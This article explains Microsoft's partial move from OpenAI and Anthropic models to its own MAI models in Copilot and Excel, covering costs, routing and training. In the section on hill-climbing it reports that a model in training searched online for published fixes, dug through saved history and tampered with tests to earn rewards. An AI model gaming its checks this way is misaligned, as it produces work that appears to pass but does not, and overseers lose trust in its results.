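# Microsoft's move to its own MAI models and its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

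## How did Microsoft come to rely on other companies' AI models?

Microsoft sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code. For most of their history, these assistants have run on other companies' models. They first used models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and later added models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and has invested in Anthropic. It is also a customer of both companies and supplies them with computing capacity through Azure, its cloud business.

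Since 2024 Microsoft has also had its own laboratory, Microsoft AI, which makes the MAI models. In July 2026, Microsoft AI announced in *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* that one of these models was now used in Excel. How much that reduces Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic depends partly on what a model does in a product like Excel and how much of the work other software does.

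### One request in Excel

Suppose an Excel user asks Copilot for a loan calculator that works out monthly payments from the amount, interest rate and term, and shows the remaining balance after each month. Copilot sends part of this job to a language model, which is a very large set of numbers. A developer has adjusted these numbers by training the model on huge amounts of text until it predicts well what text should come next. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Most of the cost of training comes before release, while inference uses chips and electricity for every request.

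The model never works on the spreadsheet directly. It can only produce text, as *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) points out about Microsoft's code editor. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools, memory and files, and turns its text into actions. Kasper compares the model to an engine and the harness to the car.

*Building Agent Mode in Excel* (tmobrien, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Excel blog, describes how the harness adds a compact "blueprint" of the workbook to a prompt before the prompt reaches the model. The blueprint covers the workbook's layout, values, objects such as charts, and the dependencies between formulas. A large workbook holds far more than a model can process at once, so the blueprint omits most of the detail, and the model can request more later. Microsoft's general term for adding a user's own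 data to a prompt is "grounding".

The model receives all of this as tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A 40-word loan-calculator prompt is therefore about 55 tokens, but the blueprint and the instructions can add many more.

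Now the model generates a plan and some code, and the harness runs the code in the workbook. Spreadsheet mistakes often produce a wrong number rather than an error message, so before each action the system also writes small tests of what the result should look like. The results go back to the model as more text. If something failed, the model generates a correction and the harness runs it. This repeats until the system determines that the task is complete. The user then has a loan table in the sheet and a short message beside it.

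Each pass through this cycle uses tokens. In VS Code, the harness rebuilds the prompt on every pass and includes the earlier results, so a long job can send much of the same material to the model many times. Reasoning models generate intermediate working before they answer, which adds tokens that the user never sees but that OpenAI bills as output. The API price is what a model's owner charges outside customers, usually per million tokens, with different rates for input and output.

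GitHub, which Microsoft owns, publishes the rates it charges Copilot customers for models from many makers. The table applies four of these rates, as listed in GitHub's *How model pricing works* in late November 2026, to a hypothetical request with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, with no discount for repeated input.

| Model | Maker | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example |
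|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.20 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Microsoft | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.015 |

In this comparison, Microsoft's model costs the customer about a fortieth as much as Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's small model costs even less, at a cent and a half. Most of the saving comes from using a small model, whoever made it. The comparison also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which isn't true, and a model with a low price per token may not be cheap if it fails and retries ten times. What Microsoft pays is different from these customer prices and depends on its contracts and the cost of its own chips.

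VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses* explains that a harness and a model can run in different places. They can also belong to different companies. In Excel, the harness has been Microsoft's from the start, but the model came from OpenAI.

### OpenAI first, then Anthropic

That arrangement goes back to July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, build supercomputing systems there with Microsoft, and make Microsoft its preferred partner for bringing new AI technologies to market (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Each company relied on the other from the beginning, because OpenAI needed computing power on a scale it could not easily get elsewhere, and Microsoft got an early claim on the resulting technology.

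The result for office workers was Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft (2023) introduced it in March of that year as a system that combined language models, "including GPT-4", with the Office applications and a company's own documents, emails and calendars. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time. Microsoft stressed that Copilot was more than ChatGPT inside Office, which was fair given how much the harness, the software around the model, does. But the quality of the model still limited what the harness could achieve.

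The Excel team ran into that limit. In Microsoft's interview *How Excel got agentic*, Mukul Singh, who led the research, recalls that the team wanted an agent that could carry out any task in a workbook from beginning to end. The best model available broke down after a couple of tool calls (requests for the harness to do something). There were debates about dropping the project or turning it into something else.

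Then OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Singh's team asked it to make a pivot table, a table that summarizes data. Its code failed because the target cells already held data. Earlier models would have repeated the error or stopped, Singh says, but o1 tried to recover, and it could continue for 20 or 30 tool calls. It still failed at the complex tasks, but OpenAI's model had given the team reason to think the idea would work. When the Excel agent launched as a preview in September 2025, it ran on OpenAI's latest reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft adds autonomous AI agents to Copilot for Office apps*.

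Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot that same month. From 24 September, customers could opt in to using Claude in Researcher, an agent that compiles reports from the web and a company's files, and in Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own agents (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's models continued to power Copilot, and Claude ran outside Microsoft-managed computing environments, under Anthropic's terms of service.

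Four months later, Microsoft offered a choice of models in Excel too. *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop* (tmobrien, 2026) announced a menu that let users pick GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The default was an Auto mode in which Copilot chooses a model for the request, which is known as routing. Routing matters more than the menu for Microsoft's dependence, because a company that controls it can move requests from one supplier to another, or to its own models, without asking users to change anything.

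### Where the MAI models came from

Microsoft had trained small language models, called Phi, for some time. Its more ambitious effort began in March 2024, when Satya Nadella, the chief executive, created a new organisation, Microsoft AI, and put Mustafa Suleyman in charge. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and then the start-up Inflection AI. Karén Simonyan, another Inflection co-founder, became chief scientist, and Microsoft hired most of the start-up's staff (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*).

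The new group was responsible for Copilot and other consumer products, and for research. In his memo to employees, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) still described the OpenAI partnership as Microsoft's most important and said that Microsoft would keep building products on OpenAI's models.

A year later, Bloomberg's Day (2025) reported in *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI’s* that Microsoft was developing a family of models called MAI and had tested them in parts of Copilot. According to one anonymous person who knew of the work, test results suggested that the models could compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because this claim had a single source and nobody outside Microsoft could try the models, it is better evidence of Microsoft's ambitions than of how well the models performed.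 By then Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company used a mix of OpenAI's models, its own, and open-source ones.

One obstacle was Microsoft's earlier deal with OpenAI, which had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of disciplines. The companies renegotiated, and in November 2025 Suleyman announced a "superintelligence team" to build models at the frontier, the highest level of capability then available. Simonyan and other core researchers shifted their focus to the team's work. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Suleyman said he expected the team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

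The team's first big release took about seven months. On 2 June 2026, at Microsoft's Build conference for developers, Suleyman presented seven models. The announcement, Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, groups them under five headings. The list in Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* shows how they add up to seven, with the "Flash" versions of the image and voice models counted separately:

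- **MAI-Thinking-1** is a reasoning model for mathematics, programming and other problems with many steps.
- **MAI-Code-1-Flash** is a small, cheap programming model for GitHub Copilot and VS Code.
- **MAI-Image-2.5** generates and edits images.
- **MAI-Image-2.5-Flash** does the same at lower cost.
- **MAI-Transcribe-1.5** turns speech into text in 43 languages.
- **MAI-Voice-2** turns text into speech in 15 languages.
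- **MAI-Voice-2-Flash** is a cheaper voice model, which Suleyman listed as "coming soon".

Only the first two models do the kind of work Copilot had been using GPT and Claude for in Excel or in a code editor. Suleyman did not present either as the world's most capable model. He called MAI-Thinking-1 medium-sized and ranked it among the strongest "in its weight class", which roughly matches his forecast from the previous November. It was Microsoft AI's first reasoning model and came nearly two years after o1.

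Suleyman stressed that Microsoft AI had trained its reasoning models from scratch, without distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He said the purpose was "long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". The models would also go on sale to outside developers, including through Foundry, Azure's catalogue of models from many makers.

Microsoft AI trained its small programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, further for Excel. The choice fits the hypothesis behind the Excel agent project, which was that Excel is in effect an obscure programming language that models handle badly because their training data contains so little of it. Singh at first doubted that his research on such languages had anything to do with spreadsheets, and the people who approached him about the project explained the parallel to him.

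### Four kinds of dependence

Self-sufficiency could mean several things, and Microsoft could achieve one without the others. For example, it could stop using OpenAI's models in Excel and still own shares in OpenAI.

Microsoft has a **technical dependence** on a supplier when none of its own models can do a task as well at an acceptable cost. Excel's wait for o1 is a clear example. This dependence can vary by task, since a model that is good enough to repair a formula may be very poor at building a financial model from scratch. Any assessment of it also goes out of date quickly, because the suppliers keep releasing better models.

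**Contractual dependence** concerns who may use which models and technology, for what purposes and until when. The old bar on AGI, for example, limited what Microsoft could attempt, regardless of the state of its research. A contract can also protect the buyer by guaranteeing access to a model for years.

**Financial dependence** between Microsoft and the two model makers is mutual. Microsoft pays OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models, they pay Microsoft to use Azure, and the value of Microsoft's investments in both companies depends on how well they do. When Microsoft moves a request from Claude to an MAI model, it may avoid a payment to Anthropic, but it also takes business from a company it has invested in.

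**Operational dependence** concerns what would happen if a supplier's model became unavailable through a breakdown, a dispute or a decision to withdraw it. Microsoft's engineers give different impressions of how easily models can be swapped. The Excel agent's reasoning engine is "model-agnostic by design", tmobrien wrote, so that the team can quickly swap in new models and evaluate them. Kasper's account of VS Code suggests that swapping takes more work. Claude and GPT models use different tools to edit files, Gemini models need reminders to call a tool instead of describing the call, and even two versions of Claude get different instructions. Before a new model ships, the team checks its tools, adjusts the defaults and reruns whole sessions. Both accounts can be true, since connecting a model takes less work than making it reliable. If a second supplier's model already works in the product,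 as Claude has in Excel since January 2026, Microsoft can send requests to it while that work goes on.

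## What did Microsoft change in July 2026, and how far has it gone?

On 7 July 2026, news broke that Microsoft had started to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own MAI models in Excel and Outlook. The MAI models were completing tens of thousands of prompts a week in the two programs, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps* (2026). The figure came from one person familiar with the work, who spoke anonymously because the matter was internal. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment.

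The reported change is smaller than the headline suggests. Bloomberg's source said that Excel and Outlook had previously relied "more heavily" on OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that both programs still used those companies' models. Bloomberg also described MAI as a small share of Microsoft's overall AI use and gave cost as the reason for the change.

A few sites that repeated the story changed the weekly figure to a daily or monthly one. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, cited Bloomberg for a second motive, data residency (keeping customers' data in a particular country or region), which Bloomberg's story doesn't mention. Stan also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic, which is consistent with Bloomberg's report.

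### Tens of thousands of prompts, in proportion

Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats, each a licence for one person, by the end of June, Nadella said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026). "Tens of thousands" of prompts a week could mean anything from 20,000 to just under 100,000, or between 0.0007 and 0.0033 MAI prompts per seat per week. At those rates, a company would need between 300 and 1,500 Copilot seats to send about one prompt a week to an MAI model from Excel and Outlook combined.

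MAI's share of all Copilot prompts is harder to work out because Microsoft doesn't publish the total. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) put the total at "many millions" a week. Even if it were only 10 million, MAI's share would be at most 1%. The total is almost certainly higher, since 10 million would mean that the average seat sent one prompt every three weeks. Microsoft told investors in late July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. If each seat sent five prompts a week, the total would be 150 million, and MAI would answer at most one in 1,500.

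Bloomberg also didn't say whether its source was counting requests or calls to a model. A single request to the Excel agent can involve dozens of calls, so if the source was counting calls, the number of people whose work reached an MAI model was even smaller.

So the July volume looks like a trial. Tens of thousands of prompts a week are enough to compare a new model with an old one on real work, but they make almost no difference to Microsoft's bills. If each of 100,000 weekly prompts would otherwise have cost $1.20, as in the earlier example on Claude Fable 5.2, the total would be about $6 million a year, compared with revenue of $90 billion a quarter.

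### Microsoft's confirmation

Microsoft confirmed part of the story on 23 July, when Microsoft AI announced that its Excel version of MAI-Code-1-Flash was live. It said user feedback put the model's quality on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks". It didn't claim parity on rarer, presumably harder tasks in the post. It also gave no number of prompts or users there, so Bloomberg's figure was still the only measure of scale.

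Microsoft AI said it was extending the same training method to Copilot Chat, Outlook, PowerPoint and other products. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's report that MAI models were already answering prompts in Outlook. Nadella published a blog post the same day, and according to ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*, Microsoft had already piloted MAI models in Outlook, with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint to follow. The three accounts would fit together if the Outlook pilot used a general MAI model while a specialized one was still in training, but that is a guess. Of the two programs in Bloomberg's story, Excel and Outlook, Microsoft AI described a model as live only in Excel.

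Nadella's post argued more broadly that companies should use the right model for each task instead of sending everything to the most expensive one. He wrote that MAI models were outperforming general-purpose frontier models in many uses, a bolder claim than Microsoft AI made for Excel. He also wrote that Microsoft was starting to route traffic in its own products to MAI models, as Shopifreaks' *Microsoft launches two in-house AI models* (2026) reported.

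Six days later, on Microsoft's quarterly earnings call, Nadella repeated the Excel comparison and argued that if every model is replaceable, Microsoft's products can keep running when one disappears. Suleyman (2026) made the same argument that day in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, listing security incidents, business disagreements and geopolitics as ways to lose a model. Bloomberg's story had been about cost alone, but the executives were now also presenting MAI as protection against losing a model that Microsoft's products depend on. A model that can handle only the common tasks in Excel would be a partial substitute at best.

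### New models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same weeks

While Microsoft was moving some prompts to its own models, it was also adding its suppliers' newest ones to Copilot. Microsoft's *AI at Work Roadmap* dates the announcements:

| Date in 2026 | Model added | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
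| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| 4 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Claude Sonnet 5 arrived five days before Bloomberg's story and GPT-5.6 two days after it. Claude Opus 5 came the day after Microsoft AI confirmed its Excel model. In total, Microsoft announced seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic in less than twelve weeks.

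The roadmap's announcements from late April to late October include no MAI models, even though Copilot was using one in Excel for at least three of those months. This suggests that Microsoft sees new Claude and GPT models as features to advertise to Copilot customers, whereas it put the MAI model into Excel as a cheaper way of doing work the product already did.

These dates don't contradict Bloomberg, since adding a model to a menu doesn't show how many prompts it receives. But they make it hard to see July as the start of a withdrawal from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude was also available in far more of Microsoft 365 Copilot than MAI's language models were. In June, Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products, found Claude in Copilot Chat, the Researcher agent, Copilot Studio, the editing agents in Excel and PowerPoint, and a separate set of agents that create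 Office files.

When Microsoft AI claimed that its Excel model was on par with GPT-5.6, it was comparing it with a current model, which had been in Microsoft 365 Copilot for only two weeks. Six weeks later, Copilot had GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison was no longer with the latest GPT model in Copilot.

### Where MAI models were already running

Microsoft had started earlier and gone further with images and speech than with the language models behind most Copilot requests. On its earnings call for the first three months of 2026, Microsoft told investors that MAI models were already generating images in Bing and PowerPoint. By late July, several products used MAI models by default, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026). The table combines these statements with the later record.

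| Product | Work done by MAI models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | Generating and editing images | Default for all of the product's work by 23 July |
| PowerPoint | Generating and editing images | Live since spring; a model for other work in development on 23 July |
| OneDrive | Editing images | Default for the main editing tasks by 23 July |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | Speaking to callers | Live by 23 July |
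| Dragon Copilot, for doctors | Transcribing consultations in 58 languages | Live by 23 July |
| GitHub Copilot | Writing code | Live since June; two newer models since 17 November |
| Excel | Common spreadsheet tasks | In use by 7 July, confirmed on 23 July |
| Outlook | Unknown | In use by 7 July according to Bloomberg; in development according to Microsoft AI |
| Copilot Chat | Unknown | In development on 23 July; no launch announced by early December |
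| Teams | Transcribing meetings | Planned; no launch date announced by early December |

Bing Image Creator is the clearest case of replacement, since Microsoft AI says it is now "100% in-house by default". But its task is much narrower than that of the Excel agent, which looked workable only after OpenAI released o1.

Among the products that need a language model, MAI has spread furthest in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft AI said millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash there between June and late July, and CRN reported that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users. "Millions" could mean as few as about 4% of those users, and would include anyone who tried the model once. Microsoft AI compared the model with OpenAI's and Anthropic's small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. If it mostly replaced those, it replaced the cheapest part of what Microsoft gets from the two companies.

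Microsoft has published a rough split of work between its own models and others for only one product, a security system called MDASH. Suleyman wrote that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was designed to handle up to 90% of the system's tasks, leaving the exceptionally hard 10% to larger models, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4. He didn't give the share it handles in actual use. OpenAI's share of the cost could easily be more than 10%, because hard tasks usually take more tokens and larger models cost more per token.

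### From August to December

Microsoft has been slow to move Teams to its own transcription model. In spring, it said it was working towards using MAI-Transcribe-1 in Copilot and Teams. In July, Stan reported that Microsoft was testing the model there, and Bloomberg reported that Suleyman expected Teams to start using a Microsoft transcription model "in the coming months". Microsoft AI has since moved on to MAI-Transcribe-2. By early December, Microsoft had not announced the switch in Teams, although it may have switched without saying so.

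According to a report by the technology news site The Information, summarized in *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026), Copilot chooses between models with a router that picks the cheapest one able to do a job without loss of quality. Teams under Charles Lamanna, the executive who runs Office and Copilot, built the router, which itself runs on a language model made at Microsoft. Most Office users now leave Copilot in its Auto mode.

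The biggest recent shift in that account was towards OpenAI. Copilot's agent mode, which works through longer tasks in Office and is now the default, had come to rely more on OpenAI's models as they caught up with Anthropic's. Under its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft pays only for the computing power to run OpenAI's models. The case for replacing them with MAI models is therefore much weaker than the case for replacing Claude, which Microsoft pays to use. A router designed to minimize cost could reduce Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models and increase its use of OpenAI's without sending many more prompts to MAI.

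On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft announced another seven MAI models. Dotson's *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (2026) reports that two of them, MAI-Code-2 and MAI-Code-2-Flash, became generally available on GitHub. The Flash model is for high-volume everyday programming. MAI-Code-2 is for demanding, long-running agent work, so it competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's larger models, which MAI-Code-1-Flash mostly did not. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts its coding quality, by Microsoft's own measure, at 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's, at a lower price.

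Microsoft had less news about Excel and Outlook. Microsoft AI's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1, from June, as its reasoning model. That day Microsoft also released Decision-1.1, a model that makes quick choices inside other software, such as where to send a request. It is built on Google's Gemma 4, so a Microsoft name on a model doesn't always mean Microsoft trained it from scratch.

By early December, Microsoft had published no figure for MAI's share of Copilot traffic, and Bloomberg's weekly number from July was still the only public measure for Excel and Outlook. On the October earnings call, Nadella presented MAI as one option alongside frontier models and open-weight models (models that anyone can download), according to *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary by the market-research company AlphaSense.

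MAI's volume has probably grown since July, but so has overall use of Microsoft's AI products. In the quarter to September, the number of customers using Copilot features that Microsoft bills by use rose by more than 75%, and use of GitHub's paid agent features more than doubled, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). At that rate of growth, MAI could double its prompts in a quarter and gain little or no share. To answer a tenth of the 150 million weekly prompts assumed earlier, it would need at least 150 times the volume that Bloomberg reported.

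## How can a smaller in-house model replace a frontier model?

To take over more of Copilot's prompts, MAI models have to do the work about as well as GPT or Claude and cost less to run. Microsoft tries to achieve this by using small models that give up general abilities a product doesn't need. For example, the ability to discuss case law or write poetry, which a frontier model has, doesn't help much with making a pivot table. Microsoft trains a small model repeatedly against one product's own tests until its score rises, a process it calls hill-climbing.

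The Excel model began as MAI-Code-1-Flash, the small programming model from June. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses only 5 billion of them for any one token, as Suleyman wrote at its launch, because it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which most parameters sit in separate groups and the model picks a few groups for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion per token, so the small model needs roughly a seventh of the computation per token.

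The Excel model also needs much less memory. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 137 gigabytes, compared with about 1,000 for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI says it can run the model on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which came out in 2020 and 2022, as well as on the latest ones. That lets Microsoft save its newest chips for models that need them.

### Practice in a simulated Excel

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Code-1-Flash extensively for agent work before the model reached Excel. According to its model card, the training used about 2 million synthetic tasks, from simple to complex, followed by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in more than 150,000 environments. Each environment is a self-contained task with its own files, tools and a way to check the result. The model trained inside the same GitHub Copilot harness that developers use, so it learned with the tools it would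 later use.

Microsoft AI then trained this model further in an Excel environment. Given the loan calculator task from earlier, for example, the model works through it as it would for a user, and a grader then scores the outcome. The grader might check that the monthly payment is correct and that the balance reaches zero after the last month. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats with another task.

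Microsoft AI's July post doesn't describe the graders or the exact recipe. But a long technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), explains how the laboratory trained its larger model, and the Excel recipe is probably similar. The larger model made 128 separate attempts at each task, and each attempt received a reward. Training then compared each reward with the others in the group:

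advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 32 of the 128 attempts succeed (scoring 1) and the rest fail (scoring 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so training also reinforces pointless steps in successful attempts, but these errors tend to cancel out over many attempts.

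This method can't teach a task that the model never gets right. If all 128 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Microsoft AI dropped tasks on which the larger model succeeded less than 10% or more than 80% of the time. Hill-climbing therefore works best on tasks that a model can already do, but not reliably.

Models also learn to earn rewards without doing the work. When Microsoft AI trained its larger model to repair software, the model searched the internet for the published fix, looked for it in the project's saved history, and tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI responded by restricting network access, deleting the later history and restoring the test files before grading. In Excel, the equivalent would be typing the right total into a cell instead of writing a formula. A grader that checked only the number would pass it, but the total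 wouldn't update when an input changed.

After a model is released, the failures people find in real use can become new tests. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella says that such failures should keep changing a company's private benchmarks. For example, feedback from developers who used GitHub Copilot showed that they cared about work on the command line and in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, so Microsoft AI concentrated on both. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the next version improved by 22% on a command-line benchmark and 15% on .NET tasks, while using 25% fewer tokens per task.

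Version 1.1 also cost about a quarter as much as the original. CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, lists the original at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and version 1.1 at $0.20 and $1.20.

### Why coding practice helps with spreadsheets

Copilot's Excel agent works largely through code. A model that has repaired thousands of programs has practised breaking a request into steps, choosing a tool and recovering from an error. It still has to learn Excel's functions and how people lay out a budget, which is the purpose of training it in the Excel environment.

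According to the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, adding maths, science and competitive-programming problems to the agent training made the model better at repairing software and using tools. But training on agent tasks neither helped nor hurt its answers to science and maths questions, so practice at one kind of work may not improve another.

MAI-Thinking-1 had no training tasks designed for work in a terminal, where users type commands to a computer. It scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of such work, while GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a far smaller model, scored 54.8% after agent training. The comparison between the two MAI models is rough because Microsoft AI ran them in different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), but it suggests that relevant training can matter more than size.

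Microsoft AI hasn't shown how much coding training contributed to the model's performance in Excel. It could test this by training a model of the same size, but with no special coding training, in the same Excel environment. If that model did nearly as well, the Excel training would account for most of the performance. This matters because Microsoft AI wants to repeat the method in Outlook and PowerPoint, where less of the work resembles programming.

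### Sending it the right requests

A model that handles only common tasks is still useful if a router sends the rest to another model. According to The State of AI, a news site, Nadella wrote in a July post that an MAI model gets the traffic when it matches or beats the frontier alternative. He told Stratechery that training models to do this routing was one of the biggest pieces of work at Microsoft.

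The price gap makes it worthwhile to try the small model first, even if it often fails. In the earlier example, a request cost $1.20 on Claude Fable 5.2 and about $0.03 on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. If Copilot tried the MAI model first and passed its failures to Claude, a 20% failure rate would bring the average cost to $0.27 per request ($0.03 plus 20% of $1.20). At these prices, trying the small model first would save money until it failed about 97% of the time.

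But the calculation assumes that Copilot detects every failure and that users don't mind waiting for a second attempt. Spreadsheet errors are often silent, so a wrong answer may reach the user without triggering that second attempt. Copilot could instead predict which model a request needs before starting work, but the wording isn't always much help. A short question such as "Why doesn't this total match?" could take an hour to answer.

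The router also needs a harness that works with every model. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft uses the GitHub Copilot harness across its products, and that the harness can switch between MAI, GPT, Claude and open-weight models. He also said that MAI models train in this harness by default. That gives them an advantage over the other models in real use and in any test Microsoft runs in the harness.

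### What Microsoft's measurements show

Microsoft made its first claim about Excel in June, before the model was live. It said a tuned MAI model performed about as well as GPT-5.4 on a mix of published and internal tests and was up to ten times as efficient. According to a footnote in Microsoft's keynote transcript, the tenfold figure was a projection. Microsoft estimated how many output tokens a dollar would buy, using OpenAI's public prices and MAI prices it had scaled for model size, but it hadn't measured the cost of finished spreadsheets.

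The July claim that the Excel model was on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks is better in one respect, because it rests on feedback from people doing real work. But Microsoft AI didn't say how many users gave feedback, what they rated, which tasks counted as common, or whether it assigned requests to the two models at random. If the router was sending easier requests to MAI and harder ones to GPT-5.6, equal ratings would mean MAI was the weaker model. Users can also approve a table without noticing a mistake in it.

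I would expect random assignment to be easy for Microsoft, which controls the product.

 It would settle the question if Microsoft published such a test.

Microsoft AI also reported that GitHub Copilot users in VS Code accepted code from MAI-Code-1-Flash about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers using it were 6% more likely to return on several days than those using GPT-5.4 Mini, and 11% more likely than those using Haiku. The model's median token use was 10% lower. Users also sent it more messages, which could mean they liked working with it or had to correct it more.

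Both rivals are small, cheap models, so these figures say nothing about how MAI-Code-1-Flash compares with a frontier model. The same applies to the benchmark results in its model card, where the only rival is Haiku 4.5:

| Benchmark | MAI-Code-1-Flash score | Haiku 4.5 score | MAI tokens per task | Haiku tokens per task | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 10,800 | 27,300 | 60% |
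| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 28,000 | 29,800 | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 15,300 | 17,200 | 11% |
| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 21,600 | 25,000 | 14% |

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) advertises "up to 60% fewer tokens", but the reduction was that large on only one of the four benchmarks. On the other three, it was much closer to the 10% that Microsoft AI later saw in real use. Microsoft AI ran both MAI-Code-1-Flash and Haiku in the Copilot harness with the same settings. That is a fair way to choose a model for Copilot, but Haiku might do better in a harness designed for it.

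### The claims for MAI-Code-2

In November, Microsoft AI compared MAI-Code-2 with two much stronger models. It claimed that MAI-Code-2 achieved 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% of the price. According to TrustList's software directory entry *MAI Code 2* (2026), the quality scores are averages over four coding benchmarks, and the costs reflect a 50% promotional discount.

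If the promotion halved only MAI-Code-2's price, the model would normally cost about 80% as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 10% as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Replacing OpenAI's model would then save much less than replacing Anthropic's.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that matched Opus 5.5 on three benchmarks but reached only 84% of its score on the fourth would still average 96% of Opus 5.5's performance. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) describes a "cliff" on SWE-Atlas, one of the four benchmarks.

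TrustList found no independent test of the model, but Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* quotes some customers. One, a developer of automated-driving software, trained the smaller MAI-Code-2-Flash on its own past corrections to code that broke an industry standard. In cases where fixes from the developer's usual frontier models had needed human rework, the tuned model produced ready-to-use fixes 44% of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost. Microsoft chose which customers to quote, but a small model should do well at this kind of job because the task is narrow, the rules are clear and there are many past examples to train on.

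### Do MAI models learn from OpenAI's?

A model that always fails at a task can't learn it by trial and reward, but it can learn by training on a stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation, and OpenAI's models would be an obvious source. If MAI models depend on those outputs for training, Microsoft is less self-sufficient than it appears, even when no OpenAI model answers the user.

In June, Suleyman wrote, "We don't distill from other labs." According to the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI used no distillation from third-party models. The report also says that the company used no text generated by language models in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and tried to remove such text from the data it collected. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that a model trained to imitate another inherits that model's design choices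 and struggles to adapt to new situations.

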